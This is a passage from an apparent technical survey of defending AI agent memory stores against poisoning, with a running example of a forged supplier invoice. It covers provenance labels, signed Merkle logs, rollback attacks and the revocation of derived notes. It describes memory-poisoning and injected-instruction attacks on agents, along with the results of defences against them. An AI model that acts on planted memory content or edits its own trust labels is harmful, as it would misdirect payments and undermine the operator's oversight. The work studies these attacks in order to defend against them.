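Attackers can also manufacture agreement. Three emails that name F add nothing in TMA-NM, because none of them comes from a trusted party. Trusted parties count as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no common source of data. Louck simulated attackers who had taken over some of the trusted parties, using three models:

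| Parties the attacker controls | Confirmations required | Attacks that succeed, simple count | Attacks that succeed, with a check for independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two that share a data source | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two independent ones | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two independent ones | 3 | 0% | 0% |

A small firm may not have two independent sources. For example, the accounting system and the bank's confirmation service don't count as two if an employee copied the account from the email into the accounting system, because that system then only repeats the email. When there aren't two independent sources, TMA-NM asks the user instead. Louck hasn't measured how often this happens.

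### Approval by a community

PerMIT also lets users share approvals, so that they don't all have to check the same entry. Every user has a verified identity and can endorse an entry at most once. After N endorsements for a given tool, the entry becomes "community-confirmed", and other users' agents can use it without a prompt. A rejection stops this process and sends the entry to a panel made up of the next users who need it. In PerMIT's main setting, the panel has 31 seats, and twenty acceptances clear the entry while twelve rejections remove it from the shared store.

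The team proves an upper limit on the chance that a harmful entry gets through in one attempt. The limit is the chance that every honest endorser misses the problem plus the chance that the panel wrongly clears the entry. If N is 10 and the attacker controls three identities, all of which can sit on the panel, a harmful entry gets through only if seven honest endorsers miss the problem or at least 17 of the 28 honest panel members accept the entry.

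| Share of honest reviewers who spot the problem | All seven endorsers miss it | The panel clears it | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 17.2% | 18% |
| 70% | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.1% |

The quality of the reviewers therefore matters far more than their number, since a larger N doesn't reduce the panel's share. The calculation also assumes that reviewers err independently. If they all use the same model to check entries, one convincing text may fool most of them. In the team's live test, up to 90 agents built shared notes on telecom support, and none of 12 planted entries became community-confirmed. All the agents in each run used the same model family, so the test may not show how a more varied community would behave.

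This method suits general knowledge that many people need, such as how to fix a phone's settings, but not details like one supplier's bank account, which only a few employees could verify. A community of 12 can't supply the 20 acceptances needed to clear a disputed entry.

### When the agent rewrites an approved note

An approval covers the text that the user saw, so a rewritten note needs a new approval. Suppose the user has confirmed account number G, and the agent writes a reminder, "usual month-end payment to G". In PerMIT, the reminder can't justify a payment, but G still matches the confirmed copy, so the agent can use it as the account without asking the user again. If the rewriting changes a digit of G, the number no longer matches and the payment needs a new approval.

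Raising a label after approval works only if the approvals are stored outside the text. Louck ran TMA-NM on top of Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, and kept the origins and confirmations in a separate record that Mem0 couldn't change. Attacks succeeded in half of the undefended runs and in none of the 96 runs with TMA-NM. With TMA-NM, 95 of 96 legitimate actions were allowed, the same number as without it.

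An approval for one action should leave the label at 0, and the gate should look up the approval event. Suppose instead that the copy of G is raised to the user's level, 2, because Ana approved a single payment. If the agent then writes a note from this copy and a remark by the user, the combining rule gives the note min(2, 2) = 2 with no limit attached, which is more authority than Ana granted.

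Only an approval for general use should create a copy with a higher label. Notes made from the copy should inherit its limits. If a note has several sources, it should take the earliest expiry date among them and allow only the purposes that all of them allow. A model may still change a value as it rewrites, such as turning thirty days into sixty, so for sensitive values the gate should accept only text that code copied or that matches the approved text exactly.

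Approvals for general use are also the ones that reduce label creep. They help most with short notes that the agent uses as sources for many other notes, such as the supplier directory. Ana would have to read the directory line by line, including the account numbers, before approving a copy. Notes the agent had already made from the old directory would stay at 0 until it rewrote them from the approved copy.

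## Signing and logging provenance records

Labels and approvals are rows in a database, so anyone who can edit those rows can raise the forged account F from 0 to 2 or add an approval that Ana never gave, and the gate will act on the change. Digital signatures and tamper-evident logs make such edits detectable. They don't help against a forged invoice that arrives by email and gets the correct label, because nobody has tampered with the store. Chen and colleagues describe signing and attestation as mature in other areas of systems security but only weakly integrated into research on agents.

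### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

Each record already holds a SHA-256 hash of its source. These hashes are always 32 bytes long. In practice nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash, so a record whose hash matches one taken earlier has not changed.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer gives to anyone who wants to check signatures. Signing software computes the signature from the private key and the record. The signature is short, at 64 bytes in the widely used Ed25519 scheme. If anyone changes even one character of the record, the check with the public key fails.

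In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 5, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 6. No entry follows the last one, so the chain can't reveal a change to it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested this on a log of 10,000 agent actions. The chain alone detected edits at nine of the ten positions they tried and missed the edit to the final entry.

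A Merkle tree also lets software check a single entry with little computation. The software hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. The root is 32 bytes long and depends on every entry and on their order.

Take a log of eight entries, and write h₃ for the hash of entry 3 and h₁₂ for the hash of h₁ and h₂ together. An inclusion proof for entry 3 consists of h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. To check it, the verifier:

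1. hashes entry 3 to get h₃,
2. combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄,
3. combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get h₁₂₃₄,
4. combines h₁₂₃₄ with h₅₆₇₈ and compares the result with the root.

If a log is stored as a Merkle tree, proving that it contains a given entry takes three hashes for a log of eight entries, and one more each time the log doubles in size. A log of a million entries therefore needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. With a hash chain, the verifier might have to go through all million entries.

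A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the same entries as a shorter one. Suppose an auditor recorded the root h₁₂₃₄ when the log had four entries. The log now has eight, and its operator sends h₅₆₇₈. If the auditor hashes the two together and gets the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Most other log sizes need a few more hashes.

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, describes PunkGo, a program that records agents' actions in such a tree. It follows RFC 6962, the 2013 specification for public logs of website certificates. The measured proof sizes match the arithmetic:

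| Entries in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof | Size | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 128 bytes | 0.03 ms |
| 100 | 7 | 224 bytes | 0.16 ms |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes | 1.4 ms |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes | 19.3 ms |

The proofs stay small, but the time to produce one grows at least in proportion to the log's length, because PunkGo first loads every hash from storage. At that rate, one proof from a log of a million entries would take about two seconds. A builder could avoid this by storing the intermediate hashes and reading only the 20 that the proof needs.

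### Signing a record step by step

MemLineage, the design by Ouyang and Hou, signs and logs every entry in the memory store. For the supplier note, the process would be:

1. The software fills in the record, including the text, writer, label, parents, time and a random number that makes every record unique.
2. It converts the record to bytes with canonical CBOR, a binary format that allows only one way to write each record.
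3. It signs those bytes with the writer's private key. The signature covers every field except the signature itself, so it covers the label and the parents.
4. It hashes the entry's id together with the signature and adds the result to an RFC 6962-style log. The text itself does not enter the log, but the signature depends on all of it.
5. When a search returns the note, the software looks up the writer's public key and checks the signature. If the check fails, it drops the note and records the failure.
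6. It checks an inclusion proof against the latest root and drops the note if this fails.
7. Only then does it read the label and pass the note to the model, with the label attached for the gate.

If someone edits the database to raise the note's label from 0 to 2, step 5 fails. If someone steals a key and inserts a signed note without logging it, step 6 fails.

In MemLineage, the host can hold the agent's private key. The model must not be able to request a signature on a record of its choosing, because an attacker who steers the model could then get a valid signature on any label. The harness should therefore compute the record's label and parents before it signs.

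The firm also cannot edit a signed label when it has a good reason to, such as lower trust in the accounting system. Instead, either the gate has to recompute the level from the signed list of origins, or the store has to add a new signed record that replaces the old one.

### Why a record needs exactly one encoding

If different field values can produce the same signed bytes, an attacker can change the fields the gate acts on without invalidating the signature. Suppose Ana approves payments to supplier 12 of up to 500 euros, and the software signs the two numbers joined together as "12500". Supplier 1 with a limit of 2,500 euros produces the same bytes, so an attacker who can edit the database but has no key can change the fields to those values and the signature will still match.

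The software can remove this ambiguity by putting each field's length before the field. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) does this for company names in a protocol that signs changes to stored memories.

JSON, the text format that most agent software uses, allows other ambiguities. An object can contain the label twice, once as 0 and once as 2, and programs differ in which one they keep. If the verifier reads 0 and the gate reads 2, the signature is valid and the payment goes through anyway.

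A record's hash can also change when its meaning has not, which causes false alarms. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that two programs may write the same JSON record with its fields in a different order, its numbers in a different form or its accented letters in a different encoding. Canonical CBOR fixes the order of fields and the form of numbers, and MemLineage rejects a record with the wrong types or lengths before it checks the signature. Saidi avoids decimals by storing each weight as a whole number of thousandths.

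The gate also has to read the label from the same signed bytes that the software verified. If a program verifies the signed record but then reads the label from a separate database column, an attacker can change the label by editing that column.

### Replacing keys

To check a signature, the software needs a registry that links each writer to a public key. If anyone could overwrite an entry, an attacker could link Ana's name to his own key and sign approvals as Ana, and her genuine records would fail verification. After mistakes in early development, Ouyang and Hou made registering the same identity twice an error and required a separate operation to replace a key.

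Verifying old entries still requires the old public key, so the registry should keep every key along with the period in which it was valid. In MutMem, each signed change refers to one such period, and the database rejects new changes signed with a revoked key.

If a thief steals an agent's signing key, the dates inside the records are no longer reliable, because the thief can sign a record today and date it last month. The firm can still use the log to identify records that existed before the theft if someone outside the firm has an earlier root. Suppose the thief took the key on 10 September and the firm's accountant has the root from 9 September. Every entry under that root existed before the theft, and the firm can treat later entries signed with that key as suspect.

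### What a signature proves

A valid signature on the supplier note shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, this label and this list of parents. It does not show that account F is genuine. Saidi points out that a false claim can be correctly signed and that a true claim can become outdated.

A signature also doesn't show what the note was made from. Signing the list of parents prevents anyone from removing the invoice later, but if the harness left the invoice out, the signed list is incomplete. Without lineage, signatures and a log stopped only one of the three kinds of attack that Ouyang and Hou simulated.

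PunkGo's log has the same limit for actions. An agent runs a command itself and then reports hashes of the command's input and output. PunkGo checks the format of these hashes but not whether they refer to real content, so the log is reliable evidence only of what the agent reported.

| Question about the supplier note | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the firm's software write this record? | Check the signature, assuming the key is still secret |
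| Has anyone changed its text, label or parents? | Check the signature |
| Was it in the log when the firm published a certain root? | Check an inclusion proof |
| Has anyone rewritten the log since then? | Check a consistency proof |
| Is it the latest version of the note? | Look for later entries about the same note |
| Does it list every parent? | Test the harness with known sources |
| Does account F belong to the supplier? | Call the supplier on a number already on file |

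### An operator who holds the keys

The administrator of the agent's server can usually read the agent's private keys, so she can write a new note with any label, sign it and add it to the log. She can also change past records. Zhang acknowledges that a user with full control of the machine can stop PunkGo, change its database and rebuild the tree.

One remedy is to move the keys to a separate signing service or hardware module that accepts requests only from the harness. Ana can sign approvals with a key on her own phone, so nobody on the server can approve a payment in her name. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that, in production, each approval carry a signature that ties the approver to the specific action.

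The other remedy is outside anchoring, or regularly giving the log's root to someone the operator does not control. The operator can still add false entries, but she cannot change older ones without failing a consistency proof. MemLineage keeps the root on the same host as the store, so it does not protect against an attacker who controls that host. Ouyang and Hou exclude such an attacker from their threat model.

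Anchoring also exposes an operator who keeps two versions of the log, each valid by itself, and shows one to Ana and the other to an auditor. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, only the configuration with anchoring detected such a fork, and it did so at all ten positions they tried.

They compare five options:

| Where the root goes | What a verifier has to trust | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
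| Nowhere outside the firm | The operator | Debugging and internal checks |
| To the other party, as a signed digest | The signing key | Two firms that already work together |
| A public transparency log | The log's operator | Parties that have agreed on a log |
| A timestamping authority | The authority | Parties that have agreed on an authority |
| A public blockchain | The chain's continued operation | Parties that have not agreed on anyone |

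At the assumed fees and exchange rate, one anchor costs about $6.89 on Ethereum and $0.0023 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Daily anchoring would cost about $2,500 a year on Ethereum or less than a dollar on the cheaper network. The small firm could also email the root to its outside accountant every evening, which gives similar evidence as long as the firm can't delete messages from the accountant's mailbox.

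The accountant has to notice if a day's root is missing, because an operator who wants to change something can delay the next anchor until the change is made. The firm also needs backups, because it can use the root to check that a record is genuine but not to recover a lost one.

### A host that replays an old copy

Suppose Ana put account G on file in September and withdrew the approval on 5 October, when the supplier reported that criminals had taken over the account. An attacker then restores a backup of the store and the log from 4 October. Every signature in it is valid, and every inclusion proof matches the restored root. The gate finds Ana's approval and allows a payment to G. Restoring the backup also removes the records of single-use approvals used on or after 5 October, so those approvals can be used again.

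To catch this, the firm has to keep the latest root and entry count where the attacker can't roll them back. When the agent starts, the software should require a consistency proof from that root to the current log. A restored log with fewer entries than the saved count fails immediately.

An attacker can also replay an old version of a single record. If a note's label changed from 1 to 0, the version labeled 1 still has a valid signature and is still in the log, which keeps everything. An inclusion proof shows that an entry once existed, but not that it is current. The store therefore needs an index of each note's latest version, and the firm has to sign and anchor that index too.

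MutMem detects the simplest form of this attack on retrieval weights, because it compares the live weight with the last signed change. But an attacker who controls the database could also delete the most recent changes, and the shorter history would probably look complete. Saidi's verifier computes one root over the histories of all memories, so the firm could check them against an outside copy of an earlier root.

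### A recorder that omits events

Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals because checking the entries in a log cannot reveal an event that the recorder skipped. Their recorder numbers events as it receives them, so an event that never reaches it leaves no gap in the numbering.

PunkGo deliberately doesn't log actions that break an agent's limits, and in one test 5 of 20 attempted actions left no entry. A memory store should record refused actions, because the firm would know from several refused payments to F that an attack is under way.

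Three measures reduce the problem:

- **One route for writes.** The database accepts notes only from the recorder, and only the gate has the bank credentials. If a note reaches the store some other way, the inclusion check at retrieval rejects it, so the agent can't use it.
- **Comparison with outside records.** The bank statement lists every payment, and the mail server lists every email it delivered. A payment with no matching log entry shows that the recorder missed something.
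- **Attested hardware.** A secure processor can prove to an outsider that the host runs a known version of the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work and note that a stolen attestation key would still defeat it.

The comparison with the bank statement needs no cryptography and also finds ordinary bugs, so the small firm should start there.

### What the other designs protect

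MemLineage signs whole entries. Other designs use the same building blocks for other parts of a memory store:

| Design | What it signs or commits to | What a verifier learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemLineage | Each entry with its label and parents | Nobody has changed the entry | Parents that the harness missed |
| MutMem | Each change to a memory's retrieval weight | Who authorised the change | Whether the memory is true |
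| Portable Agent Memory | Entries that move between agents | Which key signed the entries | How far to trust the signer |
| MemMark | Choices made while writing memories | Which system wrote a copied store | Where the content came from |

#### MutMem

A retrieval weight determines how often a memory appears in search results. An attacker could make the agent read the note about F more often by raising its weight, without changing its label. MutMem keeps all weights between 0.1 and 3.0 and adjusts them when it receives signed reports of good or bad outcomes. With the default settings, one good outcome would raise a weight of 1 to about 1.16.

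A system identity called the housekeeper signs each change. The signature covers the company, the memory, the old and new weights, and the hash of the record that authorises the change, so it fails if copied to another memory or company. In Saidi's tests, the database refused copied signatures, direct edits by ordinary programs and changes that started from an outdated weight. When the test altered stored rows directly, the verifier detected altered weights and signatures.

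MutMem also signs labels such as "likely poison", and each new label points to the one before it. In an experiment with 100 attacks, planted passages appeared among the top five search results in 94 cases when the system ignored these labels and in none when it used them. Saidi had tuned the detector on the same 100 cases, so the result may not carry over to new attacks. The experiment also did not test unsigned labels, so it measures the effect of labelling but not of signing.

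#### Portable Agent Memory

*Portable Agent Memory* signs entries for transfer between agents. The receiving firm has to get the sender's public key through a separate channel, because an attacker who forges a file could also supply a matching key.

A receiver shouldn't adopt the sender's labels unchanged, even if the signature is valid. A 0 means fully trusted in MemLineage but untrusted in the small firm's store, and the sender and receiver may also disagree about which sources deserve trust. The receiver should translate the sender's label into its own levels, then take the minimum of the translated label and the level it gives the sender. If the small firm gives a partner's agent level 1, an imported note that the partner labelled as the user's own words (level 2) gets min(1, 2) = 1.

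#### MemMark

*MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses how an owner can show that its system wrote a memory store that someone else has copied. The original logs are missing, and the copier may have rewritten any field that names the owner.

When an agent writes a memory, it often has several equally good options for which older note to update, which note to link to or how to phrase a fact. MemMark prompts the model for four options with a preference weight for each, then uses a secret key to pick one. The picks follow the weights, but together they encode a hidden message. MemMark hashes each decision into a Merkle tree for the session and signs the root.

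MemMark recovered all 40 bits of the hidden message from the store alone, while decoding with a wrong key recovered 15% of them. Signed metadata recovered nothing, but this comparison means little because ordinary metadata contains no hidden message. Average answer quality was 99.6% of the score without MemMark. When the stored content was heavily edited, average recovery fell to 47% in one of the two memory systems.

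Recovery without logs also depends on evidence that MemMark stores with each memory. Someone who copies only the text would probably not copy that evidence. MemMark could help the small firm show that a leaked supplier directory came from its agent, but it would not help the gate decide whether to pay F.

### What signing and logging cost

| System | Operation | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Record one agent action, with hash chain and Merkle tree | 0.05 ms |
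| MemLineage | Check one entry at retrieval | 0.08 ms |
| MemLineage | Sign and store one entry | 0.21 ms |
| MemLineage | Check and label eight retrieved entries | 0.72 ms |
| PunkGo | Check, record and log one state-changing action | 1.3 ms |
| MutMem | Sign and store one weight change | 4.9 ms |

The systems ran on different machines, and the figures for PunkGo and MutMem include database writes, so the table doesn't show which design is fastest. But all of these times are short compared with a call to a language model, which Ouyang and Hou put at 100 to 1,000 milliseconds.

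With the full Agent Flight Recorder system, logging an event takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Plain JSON logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes in the same test, so the system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The Agent Flight Recorder paper mistakenly reports the totals as the added overhead. One event in a hundred also triggers building a tree and signing an anchor transaction, which takes around 30 milliseconds and can run in the background. At 100 events a day, the small firm's log would grow by about 19 MB a year.

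MemLineage's figures probably leave out part of the retrieval time. The full check of one entry took only about 1 microsecond longer than the signature check alone, although checking an inclusion proof took 3 microseconds by itself. Producing that proof took another 16 microseconds with 16 entries in the log and 299 microseconds with 256. Ouyang and Hou write that this time grows with the logarithm of the log's size, but the times they measured grew slightly faster than the log itself. If that continued, producing a proof from a log of a million entries would take more than a second, and a search that returned ten notes would take more than ten seconds. Storing the intermediate hashes would avoid this, as with PunkGo.

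### When a database and an audit table are enough

If one firm runs the agent, stores the memories and is the only party that will ever check them, ordinary database controls give most of the protection:

- The harness has its own database account, and the agent's tools have no access to the tables with labels and approvals.
- The harness can add rows to an audit table but cannot change or delete them.
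- A nightly copy of both goes to write-once storage that the database administrator can't change.

These controls stop a model that follows injected instructions from editing its own labels, and they record any edits made by faulty code. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Signatures would add little if the administrator who can edit the tables can also read the signing key.

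An ordinary table also makes investigations easier. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the safety check that had evaluated a harmful command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, of which one was right, while a search by field returned only the right one. The field search worked equally well without a hash chain, so the gain came from recording events in separate fields. The researchers also note that the EU AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection.

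Signatures are worth the extra work when entries cross a trust boundary, for example when several firms write to one store, when memories move to another company's agent, or when the store runs on a server the firm doesn't control. Anchoring matters when the operator could be a party to a dispute. If the supplier claims that the firm changed its records after paying F, the firm's own audit table is weak evidence, because the firm could have edited it.

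The small firm can prepare for that dispute without managing any keys. Each evening, a script hashes the audit table and emails the hash to the accountant. If the supplier complains in December, the firm can hand over the table as it stood on the day of the payment, and the supplier's lawyer can hash it and compare the result with the accountant's email from that evening.

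## Withdrawing a source and the notes derived from it

On 12 October the real supplier phones the small firm and says it never sent the invoice of 7 September. Ana deletes the invoice's entry, e-107. The agent still has the supplier note, the directory, the payment guide, the checklist and the reminder, and all five contain the forged account F. The gate blocks payments to F because these notes have an integrity of 0. But the agent will propose the payment again every month, and a colleague who hasn't heard about the forgery may approve it.

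Deleting the invoice can even make F look safer. The supplier note's label was min(2, 1, 0) = 0, and the 0 came from e-107. If the store recomputes the label from the remaining parents, it gets min(2, 1) = 1, which meets the firm's rule for payments. A deleted parent therefore has to count as untrusted. The store can ensure this by leaving a tombstone, a marker that keeps the entry's id and deletion date after the text is deleted.

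### What remains after a deletion

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, treats deletion as a cascade because a deleted fact may remain in logs, summaries, search indexes, cached prompts and notes shared with other agents.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, put made-up secret codes in a memory store, built a summary, deleted the original record and asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for the code. The model gave the exact code in about two thirds of cases, and never in matched runs where the store had not contained it. This is unsurprising, because the summary copied the records word for word. In a second test, the store held the parts of each code in separate entries, along with a public rule for joining them. Three models still reconstructed 62% to 99% of the codes, although a search for the full code would have found nothing.

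Deleted text can also survive in files that the agent doesn't normally read. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, gave Mem0 six messages containing three secrets, then searched for the topics and deleted every match. No live memory mentioned a secret afterwards, but all three secrets were still on disk, both in Mem0's history table, which keeps the text of deleted memories, and in the search index's database file.

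A copy of F left in a history table that the agent never reads can't cause a payment, so withdrawing a forgery mainly means keeping the agent from using it. But a customer's door code left in the same table is still a privacy risk, so erasing personal data means making every copy unreadable.

### Following the lineage graph forward

Code finds every entry that lists e-107 as a parent, then every entry that lists one of those as a parent, and so on until it finds no more. For the invoice, this gives the five notes that contain F.

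Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, use such a search and treat each descendant according to its type:

| Descendant | What MemTX does | Example at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Revokes it permanently | "The supplier's account is F" |
| Summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Quarantines it until something rebuilds it from the surviving sources | The supplier directory |
| Reversible action | Logs that it needs reversing | A draft payment |
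| Irreversible action | Logs it as a leaked effect | A completed payment to F |

MemTX also blocks new entries derived from a revoked one. Li and colleagues used a program to check 5.5 million states of a small version of the system and found no case where a descendant escaped revocation. An earlier check had exposed a path on which the software skipped the descendants, so they kept that case as a regression test.

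Li and colleagues also built 90 test cases with corrupted shared memory, such as a refund based on a polluted tool result. Removing the cascade lowered task success by about eleven percentage points on both models they used for this comparison. In a separate test of 24 refund decisions, MemTX was the only one of nine methods that caused no wrong refund with any of five models. The researchers designed these cases around the failures that MemTX addresses, so the results provide little evidence of how common such failures are.

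The search finds only recorded links. In one group of harder cases, the agent copied private content into a shared summary without declaring its source, and every method failed every case. This is another reason to have the harness record parents instead of the model.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, measured what missing links cost. Their system withdraws all descendants first and repairs them afterwards, so that the agent can't use a bad note while the repair is running. With complete links, no affected item stayed in use. When they deleted links at random, the share rose quickly:

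| Links missing | Affected items still in use | 1 − (1 − p)¹⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

The last column shows what would happen if each affected item depended on a chain of 19 links, all of which had to survive. These predictions fit the measurements well, although the real graphs have more varied shapes. Six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep, left between 70% and 94% of affected items in use, because none has a step that withdraws descendants.

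Searching the text for F is a useful second check, but it works less well for indirect facts. *MemCut* (2026), a study of what agents still reveal after a clean-up, found that chains of relations were the easiest facts to recover in 12 of 16 configurations. The entries that form such a chain name the right people and firms but may share few words with the deletion request.

### Checking a counter when the agent uses a note

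The graph search has to reach every copy, including those in caches and saved checkpoints. ClawMMU, by Hu and colleagues, avoids this by checking each note when it is used. Each page, its unit of memory, has a revocation counter that starts at 0 and goes up by one when the owner revokes or corrects the page. A derived note stores the counter values, at the time it was derived, of every page it came from, directly or indirectly. If any stored value is lower than the page's current counter, the note's label is no longer valid.

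The reminder about F descends from eight original entries and four intermediate notes, so it stores twelve counters. The table follows the one for the invoice:

| Date | Event | Current counter | Counter in the reminder | Stored label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October | Agent writes the reminder | 0 | 0 | Valid |
| 12 October | Ana revokes the invoice | 1 | 0 | Void |
| 14 October | Administrator restores a checkpoint from 10 October | 1 | 0 | Void |
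| 14 October | Same restore, if the checkpoint had included the current counters | 0 | 0 | Valid, wrongly |

The last row explains why ClawMMU keeps the current counters outside checkpoints.

Voiding the reminder's label changes little because its integrity was already 0. Revocation matters more when someone has raised a label. If Ana had put F on file in September, the approved copy would have an integrity of 2 and the gate would allow the payment. The copy must therefore list the invoice among its origins even though a person approved it, so that revoking the invoice also stops payments based on the copy.

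After a mismatch, ClawMMU relabels the note as if it had just arrived from outside. The model can still read the note, but the gate rejects any sensitive value that traces to a revoked source. A store could instead hide the note, which would also stop the agent from proposing the payment again.

If the firm corrects a supplier's postcode in a record that also contains the payment terms, every note based on that record becomes void, including notes about the terms. Storing one fact per page means that a correction voids fewer unrelated notes.

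Counters and the graph search work well together because raising the counter immediately stops the gate from relying on any descendant, and the search can then delete or rebuild the affected notes in the background. ClawMMU is still only a design, so nobody has measured how well the check works in practice.

#### Actions repeated after a restore

An agent restored from the checkpoint of 10 October has no memory of a payment it made on the 11th and may make it again. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a study of saving and resuming agent workflows, describes this as one of two attacks on restored agents. The other reuses permissions that the agent had already used up.

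*ACRFence* (2026) proposes logging irreversible tool calls and checking the log after a restore. If the agent repeats a payment, the software returns the recorded result instead of paying again. If the recipient has changed, the software blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the agent's history. A language model decides whether two calls mean the same thing. For payments, code that compares the recipient, amount and invoice number would be more predictable.

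### Notes whose reasons have lapsed

Suppose Ana confirmed another supplier's account in September by calling the phone number on file, and the agent stored "account confirmed". In October the firm learns that a forged email had changed that number before her call. The note still accurately records what Ana did, but the confirmation is now worthless. The report of the forgery mentions only the phone number, so a search for the account may never return that report.

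Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, present Tether, a memory design for this problem. It works in four steps:

1. After each session, a model writes short records. A record of a check also lists the exact items and versions on which the result depends.
2. When a session reveals that an item has failed, the model changes that item's own record.
3. Before the agent reads its memory, code follows the dependencies through the whole store. If any of them has failed or has a newer version, the code shows the result as unsettled.
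4. The agent repeats the unsettled checks and relies on the others.

The code recomputes step 3 at every read and never stores the result. When the researchers stored it, in later sessions the agent used values that nobody had stated, and it made more mistakes.

The tests of Tether used simulated conversations in which an agent verifies and publishes software, research data and manufactured parts. A failure came up many sessions after the original check, and the notice named only the failed item. The middle column covers sound items that depended on a failed one.

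| Memory | Failing items published | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts without dependencies | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, with all earlier results unsettled after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Tether therefore ran 37% fewer checks than checking everything would have required, and it published almost no failing items. Distrusting all earlier results was just as safe but reduced checks by only 17%.

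The result depends on the dependencies being complete. In these conversations, the user stated them in the same message that asked for the check. When the user stated them in a different session, the share of failing items published rose to 9.4% or 22.1%, depending on the order. Tether published 1 of 370 failing items whose chain of dependencies was complete, and 40 of 81 whose chain had a gap. When a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wrote the records, Tether published 30% of failing items. Wang and colleagues recommend that an agent keep checking everything if even one such mistake would be unacceptable.

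For the small firm, the entry for Ana's phone call should list the phone number's entry as a parent. Revoking the email that changed the number would then make the confirmation unsettled, and the gate would require Ana to confirm the account again.

### One bad source among five

Suppose the agent summarized five supplier emails from September, one of which was the forged invoice. The firm has to decide what to do with the whole summary.

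| Choice | Drawback | What the store must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the summary | Loses what the four genuine emails contributed | The list of parents |
| Mark it as withdrawn | Useless unless search and the gate both read the mark | The list of parents and a status field |
| Rebuild it from the four genuine emails | Costs a model call and may change other details | The list of parents, the text of the four emails and the consolidation prompt |
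| Remove one field | Works only for structured notes | Parents for each field, from separate extractions |

Marking withdrawn material instead of deleting it suits investigations. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Kumiho that keeps every old revision for auditing and leaves deprecated ones out of normal searches.

Rebuilding preserves the most, but the old summary must be kept out of the model's input, or the model may copy F into the new one. The new note needs its own id and parents, and a label computed from the four emails. If a parent is also an affected note, code has to rebuild the parent first. For example, the firm has to rebuild the supplier note from the supplier's name and the payment terms before rebuilding the directory.

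How often rebuilding works depends on what the notes contain. After deletions, Zhao and colleagues could restore at most 24.6% of the candidates for repair in one benchmark and 5.5% in another, where many items couldn't exist without the deleted input. Ameur and colleagues had more success with summaries of long conversations. Deleting 1% of the messages and everything derived from them cut the agent's score from 27.8 to 13.8 on questions it should still have been able to answer. Summarising the affected sessions again took 19 minutes and raised the score to 27.9.

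A rebuilt note also needs checking. *MemShift* (2026), a paper on keeping derived memories up to date, points out that software build systems benefit from rebuilds that always give the same result, which a language model does not guarantee. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a format check alone passed 88.6% of bad replacements, a check on past tasks alone passed 29.8%, and the two together passed none.

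The number of notes to repair depends on how much the model read while writing each one. As with label creep, if a share p of the messages is deleted, the chance that this affects a note drawn from f messages is 1 − (1 − p)ᶠ. In the experiments by Ameur and colleagues, notes written from whole sessions and earlier summaries drew on about 182 messages each, and deleting 1% of the messages affected 73.0% of the notes. Notes written from four messages at a time drew on 3.8 messages each, and the same deletion affected 3.8% of them. The agent answered questions better with these smaller notes. A builder who expects many withdrawals should therefore keep the model's input short from the start.

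### Erasing personal data from an append-only log

Because an append-only log keeps everything, it proves that nobody has changed the record. But keeping everything can conflict with Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on certain grounds, such as when a firm no longer needs it. Exceptions include data that a law requires the firm to keep or that the firm needs for a legal claim. The firm may therefore have to keep a courier's invoice for tax purposes but erase the mobile number that the agent copied from the invoice into its notes.

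The simplest solution is to keep personal data out of the log. The log stores a hash of each entry, and the text is stored in an ordinary table where the firm can replace it with a tombstone. Inclusion proofs still work afterwards because they need only the hashes. The audit table that the firm hashes for its accountant each evening should also contain hashes instead of text. Otherwise, erasing a phone number would change the table, and it would no longer match the hashes in the accountant's mailbox.

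#### Destroying the key

If the firm encrypts the text, it can erase every copy at once by destroying the key, including copies in backups that it can't edit. One key per entry isn't enough, because a summary of the entry has a different key. Ameur and colleagues solve this in a system called Linera, where the key to a derived note depends on the keys of all its parents:

key(note) = H(key(parent 1), …, key(parent n), the note's own secret)

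H is a one-way function. If the firm destroys the key to the courier's email, nobody can compute the keys to notes derived from that email, and the software doesn't have to find those notes. A single master key generates the keys of all original entries. To forget an entry, the software replaces the master key with one that generates every key except that entry's.

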